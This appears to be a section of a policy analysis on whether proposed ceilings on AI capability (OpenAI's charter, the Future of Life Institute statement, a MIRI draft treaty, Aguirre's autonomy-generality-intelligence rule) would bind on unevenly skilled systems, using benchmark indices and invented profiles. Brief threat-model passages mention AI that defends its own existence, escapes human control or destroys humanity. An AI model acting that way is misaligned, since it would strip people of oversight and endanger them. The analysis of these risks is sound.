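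There is an indirect link to people through METR's time horizons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, with the formula

$$\text{horizon}=e^{\,3.69\,C-4.58}.$$

If the result is in minutes, GPT-5 gets about 181, or three hours, which is not far from METR's measurement of 2 hours 17 minutes. A limit of eight hours would correspond to a capability of

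$$C=\frac{\ln 480+4.58}{3.69}=2.91,$$

or 0.26 above GPT-5. At the paper's estimated rate of 0.55 a year, models would cover that distance in about six months. But this ceiling would limit how long a task a model can do, and the formula still gives no value for a person. An expert who is given a month can finish a month-long project, so she has no time horizon to put into it.

### Rising together without being level

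High correlations between tests do not help to place people on an index, because the correlations are calculated without people's scores. The invented scores below show this.

| | Mathematics | Puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Model B | 75 | 35 | 55 |
| Model C | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| People | 40 | 80 | 60 |

The models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, so a single component explains all of the variance. Yet every model is far better than people at mathematics and far worse at puzzles. A ceiling set at the human average of 60 would allow models A and B, although both are superhuman at mathematics.

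A correlation depends only on how far each model is from the average of the models. Subtracting the human score $h_i$ from every score on test $i$ therefore changes nothing:

$$\text{corr}(s_1-h_1,\;s_2-h_2)=\text{corr}(s_1,s_2).$$

The correlation between the three AI systems' mathematics and puzzle scores would be 1 whether people scored 5 or 95 on either test. Adding people to the table as a fourth test-taker lowers it to −0.45.

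The ECI's formula cannot exactly fit a table in which people beat model A at puzzles but A beats people at mathematics. In the formula, every benchmark score rises with capability, so a test-taker who beats another on one test should beat it on all of them.

An index of models can still be useful if a regulator compares models with people test by test instead of setting a single human level. In the table, a model's mathematics score is always its average plus 20, and its puzzle score is its average minus 20. Models therefore pass people at mathematics when their average reaches 20, but at puzzles only when it reaches 100. Human level on the index is a range from 20 to 100, and a ceiling that allows no superhuman ability has to be set at 20.

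The same can be done with real benchmarks. If people score $h_b$ on benchmark $b$, as a fraction of 1, models of the following capability should match them:

$$C=D_b+\frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{h_b}{1-h_b}.$$

With a human score of 60% on the invented benchmark above, this gives 2.20. It gives no finite answer for a test where people score 100%. The result is also only a prediction about a typical model, so a model from a developer who specialised could pass people earlier.

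### Putting people on the index

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tried to add people to the ECI directly. It treats nine groups, from the average person to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. To fit them on one scale, the lab had to remove eight benchmarks that people find easy, such as ARC-AGI's puzzles. Most people score nearly full marks on such tests and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, whereas many models do the opposite. Removing the easy benchmarks made a single scale possible, but it also left out the abilities in which people were ahead.

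The lab then put all the benchmarks back and modeled each test-taker with four abilities instead of one. This version predicted held-out scores much better than the single index did. The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

- On scientific knowledge, the best models were above every human group. On GPQA's hardest questions, for example, the best model scored 94.6% and experts 81.2%.
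- On "fluid intelligence", mostly abstract puzzles, the best models had probably passed the average person by late August 2026 but not the experts.
- On long practical tasks, they were about level with a skilled generalist.
- On older question-answering tests, people appeared to lead, but only because nobody had run those tests on recent models.

The models' lead in science probably overstates what they can do. Every model on that scale since 2023 has scored above the human groups, which the lab takes as a sign that the tests reward broad recall more than research ability.

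These positions are uncertain because the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. To get a stable answer, it had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were below the average person on fluid intelligence. Testing more people on more benchmarks would reduce this uncertainty more than better statistics would.

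In the lab's model, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, which seems closer to how many real projects work, but the calculation did not converge.

### Difficulty levels based on people

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start by rating the questions instead of the test-takers, scoring each question on 18 scales. Most cover abilities such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and two cover features that make any question harder, such as length. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above.

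The levels refer to the human population. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{\,l-1}$ can answer a question of level $l$, so nearly everyone can answer one at level 1, one in ten at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Formally, the level should be the smallest $l$ for which at least 95% of random groups of $10^l$ people contain someone with the right answer (the paper has "highest", but every larger $l$ passes too). By the earlier formula for panels of people, groups of $n$ reach 95% when about $3/n$ of people can answer, so between 0.3% and 3% of people can answer a level-3 question.

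OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and three examples for each level. As a check, five team members rated a sample of 900, and their consensus ratings were close to GPT-4o's on every scale.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success on questions that require no higher level on any other scale. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from 2024, reached 4.3 in natural science. By the rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{3.3}$, or 2,000, can answer a question at that level. The ECI lacks this kind of human anchor. A model's ability score also doesn't change when another company releases a model, because it depends only on the model's own answers.

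The anchor applies to single questions, not to a person's overall knowledge. The 1 in 2,000 people who can answer a question about volcanoes may not be the same people who can answer one about proteins. A model that scores 4.3 across natural science may therefore have broader knowledge than any of them.

Most of the evidence for the levels also comes from education statistics. Zhou and colleagues matched knowledge levels to stages of schooling, from elementary to graduate, noticed that each step cut the number of people who could answer by a factor of roughly ten, and extended the pattern to the other scales. But the number of people who finish graduate school is a poor guide to how many can solve a level-5 logic puzzle. A regulator would have to test people on the questions before writing a level into a rule.

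The scales predict results on new tasks. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions the model would get right, using only the ratings. They scored each program by how often it rated a question the model got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one the model got wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Questions being predicted | From the ratings | From the text, by a trained language model |
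|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for models that reason step by step. For o1, OpenAI's strongest model in the study, it dropped from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. Current models are much stronger than o1, so a ceiling meant for them would need questions well above level 5.

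In these results, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training to reason step by step mostly improved logical and quantitative reasoning and the ability to work out what other people think. Only about 300 questions tested that last ability. Developers can therefore raise some abilities much more than others, as we would expect in Burnham's contingent world.

### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

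In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejected single scales of intelligence. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept". Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, he wrote, and a squirrel remembers where it left thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He expected AI systems to exceed people in many ways, but no single system to do everything better, because every design involves trade-offs. Machines as a class can outrun and outlift anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

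*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, concedes that no mind can be perfectly general or infinitely intelligent, but argues that a dangerous system needs to beat people only at the skills that help in predicting and changing the world. It also doubts that trade-offs will hold AI back, because many limits on human intelligence come from biology, such as the brain's energy use and the size of the birth canal, and because mental abilities in people mostly go together instead of competing.

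AI models have improved on most benchmarks at once, which supports the reply on trade-offs. This doesn't answer Kelly's point about measurement, because someone still has to list the skills that matter, and the post admits that nobody knows very well which they are. The link between abilities also doesn't show where people stand, as the invented table illustrates.

Kelly concludes more than his argument supports. A box that is longer, wider and taller than another is bigger, even though size has three dimensions. Likewise, a system that beat people on every ability would be smarter than humans in any reasonable sense. The comparison fails only when each side is better at something, as is true of every model in the table and, so far, of real models. Kelly's own example of machines also suggests that a limit doesn't need a single scale. Laws restrict the speed and weight of lorries separately,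 without anyone having to define a lorry's overall strength.

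## Would any proposed ceiling bind on an uneven system?

Limits on lorries work because legislators wrote them as numbers. Proposed limits on AI are mostly defined in words, and each definition implies a reference population, a list of abilities and an aggregation rule, whether or not its writers meant to choose them. The profiles of two systems are enough to show what these definitions would do. System A is invented and has z-scores of (+3, +3, 0, −2, −4). Fable 5.2 is very strong in mathematics but judges its own work poorly.

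### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify which humans, though the natural reading seems to be the people who now do each job. The definition covers all paid work, and a system must outperform humans at more than half of it.

OpenAI's charter doesn't forbid AGI, since the company's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, preferably by building it. But the charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so the commitment depends on a forecast of how soon a rival will fix its systems' remaining weaknesses.

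Outperforming people at a majority of jobs is harder than it sounds, because most jobs need several abilities at once. Suppose there are five abilities, every combination of them is equally valuable, and a system outperforms people at a job only if it beats them at every ability the job needs. The table gives the share of jobs at which it would outperform people.

| Abilities in which the system beats people | Jobs that need one ability | Jobs that need two | Jobs that need three |
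|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 (system A) | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If each job needs two of the five abilities, a system must beat people at four of them before it outperforms people at most jobs. If each job needs three, it must beat people at all five. So a rule about most jobs can amount to a rule about nearly all abilities. The charter also isn't limited to mental work. If physical jobs made up 40% of all work by value (an invented figure), software without a body would have to outperform people at more than 50/60, or 83%, of the rest.

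System A is well under this line. Fable probably is too, although nobody has measured its share of all paid work. Morris and colleagues point out that a system whose strengths match one sector could replace workers there long before it reached a general milestone, so whole professions could shrink without any system crossing the line.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered another test, under which AGI is an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. A very uneven system might pass the profit test years before it met the charter's definition. OpenAI's emphasis has also shifted. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in 2026 as more political and more concerned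 with the present.

### All humans, essentially all tasks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, released the most widely signed proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. Its more than 71,000 signatories want a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably.

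The prohibition itself does not define superintelligence, but the paragraph of context above it does, where it describes companies that aim to build systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" sets the bar at the best person in each task, and "essentially all" means that a system's weakest tasks largely determine whether it qualifies.

System A is very far from that. If scores follow a bell curve, its z-score of +3 on its two best abilities puts it ahead of all but about one person in 740, so roughly 11 million of the world's eight billion people are better than A at each of them. On the same assumption, which is shaky this far from the average, the best of eight billion people would be at about +6.3. A's weakest ability would have to rise by 10.3 standard deviations to pass that person.

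A small change in wording greatly changes the threshold. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". With five abilities, "most" means at least three, so A's third-best ability would have to reach +6.3, while its two weakest could stay where they are.

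Suppose all of A's abilities improve by two standard deviations a year. A would beat everyone alive at its two strengths after 1.7 years. It would meet the press release's definition of superintelligence after 3.2 years and the statement's after 5.2 years. Under the statement's wording, a developer could therefore sell, for three and a half years, a system that no human could match at two important skills.

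This kind of gap can last, as it did in Go. Years after Go programs had beaten the world's best players, researchers trained another program to find a blind spot in one of the strongest, and an amateur then used that blind spot to win games. A critic who required superiority in essentially every kind of position could still have denied that the programs were superhuman.

The signatories also want to prohibit development, which means stopping a project before anyone can test the result. A regulator would have to predict that a planned system will cross the line, and the statement gives no method for making that prediction.

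### Able to destroy humanity

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a prohibition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers extinction a likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence.

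Article II defines artificial superintelligence as AI whose thinking is so far beyond people's that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". It names no reference population and lists no abilities. In effect, it judges a system by its weakest ability among those needed for one dangerous project. A's score of −4 therefore keeps it below the threshold only if destroying humanity requires that ability; a score of −4 in spelling, for example, would not keep it below.

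The looser definition in Scher and colleagues' introduction, "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", would exempt a system that wrote poetry badly, even if it could kill everyone. The treaty text is better on this point. Another version of the treaty, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing for a ban, defines superintelligence in the same words as the treaty text in its *Article II*.

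Article II may also cover speed and numbers. It defines AI as "a computational system" that performs tasks requiring cognition, so a regulator could arguably count thousands of cooperating copies as one system and assess what they could do together. But the AI itself must be able to plan and carry out the destruction, so a system that could only help a terrorist build a pathogen would not qualify. Scher and colleagues worry about such misuse but think humanity would probably survive it.

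Nobody can test the condition, because safe experiments can only measure parts of the project and someone has to guess whether the parts add up to the whole. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities, and their agreement does not depend on measuring this ability. Article I also bars activities that "materially advance toward ASI", and Article II presumes that anyone who breaks the agreement's separate limits on training without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

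Scher and colleagues compare this with the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, an existing treaty that bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. A state could test such a weapon, or make one by accident, without clearly breaking that rule. They want a stricter rule because they don't know where the point of no return is.

The resulting halt would stop Fable's successors whatever their mix of abilities. Exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars would preserve some of the benefits, but the general models that people now use could not improve much. Scher and colleagues also aim to stop before AI can automate AI research, which a system could become able to do while remaining worse than people at many other things.

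### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

On his website Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre objects to defining AGI as human-level AI because AI capabilities are uneven, asking "which humans, and at which capabilities is it human level?" He prefers to define it by its autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Systems with high levels of all three, he writes, "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure".

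System A would be allowed, because it is poor at too many things to count as general. Fable is harder to place, because "high" has no number attached. The table of system types on the Keep the Future Human site includes partial AGI, which performs most tasks at expert level with "significant but limited autonomy". The table tentatively gives o3, an OpenAI model from before GPT-5, as an example when it is equipped with tools. If o3 might belong there, Fable almost certainly does. Fable is not full AGI, because it can't autonomously do "roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level".

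A ban that began at the partial tier would already apply to the leading models. One that began at full AGI would not apply until weaknesses in judgement and on long projects disappeared. Both readings use experts as the reference population, which answers Aguirre's question about which humans, but they specify which abilities only as "most" or "roughly all".

### A line without a level

President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the companies promise internal controls over their models, a team to check the controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should also prevent models from hacking into systems unintentionally. None of the four commitments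 sets a level of capability that a model must not exceed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the accord is a single page and that signing it was voluntary.

On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In that usage, the term covers spam filters as well as Fable. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* reports that the order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition. Until Congress passes one, the definition of AI in a 2020 statute stands. In the meantime, anyone asking the United States government to prohibit superintelligence would have to specify that they did not mean all AI.

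### Which lines would already apply?

| Line | Humans | Abilities | Rule | System A | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unspecified | All paid work | More than half | Under | Probably under |
| Future of Life Institute, statement | Everyone | Cognitive tasks | Essentially all, by a clear margin | Under | Under |
| Future of Life Institute, press release | Everyone | Cognitive tasks | More than half | Under | Probably under |
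| Scher and colleagues, Article II | None | Whatever destroying humanity needs | All of those | Depends on which abilities | Presumably under |
| Keep the Future Human | Experts | Autonomy, generality, intelligence | All three high | Under | Depends on "high" |
| White House accord | None | None | None | No line | No line |

Aguirre's proposed ceiling is the only one that Fable might already have exceeded. Both systems would exceed a strict ceiling that barred any ability above the typical adult's, but so would a pocket calculator, which is probably why none of these proposals includes such a ceiling.

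In every other case, some weakness keeps Fable under the ceiling, but the ceilings differ in which weaknesses count. Almost any weakness exempts a system under the statement's wording, whereas Article II counts only weaknesses that would stop the system from destroying humanity. Developers work hard to remove weaknesses for commercial reasons. A regulator who checked only whether a system had crossed the ceiling would see no change for years and then a sudden breach, by which time the system's strengths might far exceed any person's.

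### Danger without an AGI moment

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who leads the International AI Safety Report, thinks the dangers could come before such a breach. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that if AI stays jagged there may never be "an AGI moment", and that AI with dangerous capabilities could already exist. Das quotes him in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* as calling the idea of AGI reaching human level "meaningless", because people will have systems that are extremely weak in some ways and "dangerous in the wrong hands".

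According to Bengio's report, for example, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and attackers linked to governments were already using general-purpose AI. An attacker can use a system that is good at finding vulnerabilities even if it is bad at unrelated tasks. Bengio concludes that scientists should evaluate particular risks and abilities carefully, which a ceiling on a system's overall level would not require.

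The same unevenness has exposed differences between definitions of AGI that used to seem interchangeable. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in a 2026 essay that if AI had progressed smoothly, say from preschooler to graduate, it would have met the various definitions at about the same time. Because AI is jagged, it may meet them at very different times. She compares AGI to a cloud that looks like one object from a distance but is many scattered points from inside. Serious people claimed that AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, while others still expected to wait a decade or more.

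Toner would replace the word with specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI that is as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She thinks superintelligence is still far enough away for that word to be useful. But she quotes a warning from Ajeya Cotra that people interpret phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in "massively different ways", and the statement on superintelligence uses nearly the same phrases.

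Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied that vagueness near a destination does not make the destination unreal. He has a point. Even if the exact threshold is unclear, a system that beat everyone at everything would be a superintelligence by any definition in the table. The disagreement about February 2026 is therefore not evidence that such a system is impossible or harmless.

Irving's reply is enough for someone deciding whether to worry, but a regulator has to choose a particular point at which to act, even though the boundary is vague. Traffic laws handle dusk by requiring headlights from a set time, such as half an hour after sunset. That choice is arbitrary but harmless, because darkness falls at nearly the same moment for everyone. AI may meet different definitions of human level years apart, so choosing one definition means deciding how much danger to accept.

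### Separate limits for dangerous abilities

Toner's milestones and Bengio's call for evaluations both suggest replacing the single ceiling with several limits. Hendrycks and colleagues offer definitions that such limits could use. Cyberwarfare AI can "design and execute sophisticated, multi-stage cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure". Self-Sustaining AI can run indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. Recursive AI can carry out all of AI research without human input and produce markedly better systems. These definitions need no human baseline because they don't compare a system's performance with a human score.

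AI companies already use limits of this kind in their safety frameworks to detect spikes, or sudden strengths, in a few abilities. OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical level for cyber ability. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. About seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. Astra's score on the legal benchmark was almost as low as Fable's, so a limit on the average or the floor could easily have missed its cyber ability.

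In biology, by contrast, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Yet the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it adds a lot to what they could do without it. Anthropic later found failures of judgement in Mythos 5.2's biology work, which suggest one reason why a model might help a great deal and still fall short of the threshold. Inventing a weapon takes several abilities, so even a threshold for one field can depend on the weakest ability within it.

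Uplift is a better measure of misuse risk than a comparison between the system and a person, because it measures what the two can do together, including when the person handles the parts the system does badly.

However, separate limits don't account for how abilities combine. Suppose an attack has five stages and a criminal working alone has a 50% chance of completing each. His chance of completing all five is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. If a system raises his chance at each stage to 70%, his overall chance rises to $0.7^5$, or about 17%. A regulator who tested each stage separately might find no improvement large enough to cause concern, even though the attack has become over five times as likely to succeed. Separate limits also miss any dangerous ability that nobody thought to list.

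The companies' thresholds are also not ceilings in the strict sense, because crossing one triggers safeguards, not a ban. OpenAI released Astra two days after the Critical determination, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. This deprives ordinary security engineers of a useful tool, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. But the model's other abilities remain available, so this approach sacrifices far less usefulness than a general halt.

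### Watching the floor and the spikes together

Morris and colleagues think that limits on individual abilities will work better if evaluators also track the general floor. They argue that specialised abilities develop more readily from a higher floor, so evaluators can treat a rising floor as a warning of spikes that have not yet appeared. Tracking only the floor would leave society exposed to surprises. For example, a sudden jump in a system's ability to find software flaws could let attackers into power grids or banks before the owners had improved their defences.

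They suggest that uneven systems could be more dangerous than even ones in some ways and safer in others. A system with superhuman coding ability and little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences, which they call the "Golem Problem". The same system would probably need people to make up for its weaknesses, so it might be less likely to escape human control. They say researchers still need to test how unevenness relates to real risks.

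System A shows why a regulator needs to see both numbers. With clipping at 3, its jaggedness index is 2.48. If the developer raises its two weakest abilities to the human average, the profile becomes (+3, +3, 0, 0, 0) and the index falls to 1.47. The system looks smoother, but it has kept its strengths and can now work without help on tasks it used to fail. Morris and colleagues suggest that a large change in the index may signal trouble because abilities are diverging, but that a smoother, rising floor may also signal trouble. Since either a rise or a fall in the index could be a warning sign, it is better to report the floor and the peaks themselves.

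They offer a rough idea of where concern should begin. Systems whose floor stays at "Emerging", the level of an unskilled person or slightly better, are less likely to have large effects on society even if they excel at a few things. A system with a "Competent" floor, equal to the median skilled adult, and certain spikes might pose risks that the original levels associated with much stronger systems. This is a conjecture, and it concerns systems working mostly on their own, since a skilled criminal can use his own abilities to make up for a system's weak areas.

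Floors are also hard to measure. The lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low, because it often comes from a test on which the system was unlucky. Suppose a system is exactly at the human average in ten abilities and each measurement has a standard error of 0.3 human standard deviations. The lowest score will average −0.46 and the highest +0.46. With the 232 work activities in O*NET, both errors grow to about 0.8. A regulator who waited for the measured floor to reach the human average would act too late, and one who watched the peaks would overestimate them. Retesting the extreme abilities with new questions would remove most of this error.

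Monitoring alone doesn't restrict a system, so it doesn't make the system less useful, though testing costs money. Someone still has to decide what to do when the floor rises, and Morris and colleagues leave that decision to developers and governments.

### Forbidding combinations

A ban on combinations would restrict what developers can build, whereas monitoring only provides warnings. Aguirre's version would still allow systems with any two of his three properties. AlphaFold is extremely competent at one task but has no independence. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. A chatbot can be clever and broad if a person decides what to do with each answer. Aguirre calls the systems he wants to keep "Tool AI", and they include much of what people find useful today.

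Aguirre's rule would restrict general agents that work unsupervised for hours or days. It might forbid the kind of system that updated twelve Cochrane reviews in two days, or require a person to approve each step, which would make the system much slower. AI companies are now concentrating on these products, so the loss would be considerable, though smaller than under an agreement that stopped all general models from improving.

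Such a ban would cover a capable, independent generalist before it surpassed everyone at everything, which is an advantage over the statement on superintelligence. But Aguirre's rule alone would permit a specialist, such as a program that did nothing but break into computers, on its own and better than any human. That program would have high autonomy and high intelligence but low generality. A regulator would need a separate limit on hacking.

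She could instead forbid more specific combinations, such as expertise in both virology and laboratory automation. But ten sensitive abilities make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and most of those combinations are harmless or useful, so she would have to know which few to forbid.

Users could also easily recreate a banned combination. Autonomy depends partly on the software around a model, so a user can make a chatbot more autonomous by running it in a loop that feeds each answer back as the next instruction. If a developer complied with the ban by leaving out autonomy, customers could quickly add it back. Generality would be harder to add because that usually takes further training, but a user could connect a system trained in virology to another that controls laboratory equipment. Each would comply on its own, so the rule would have to cover combined systems as well as individual models.
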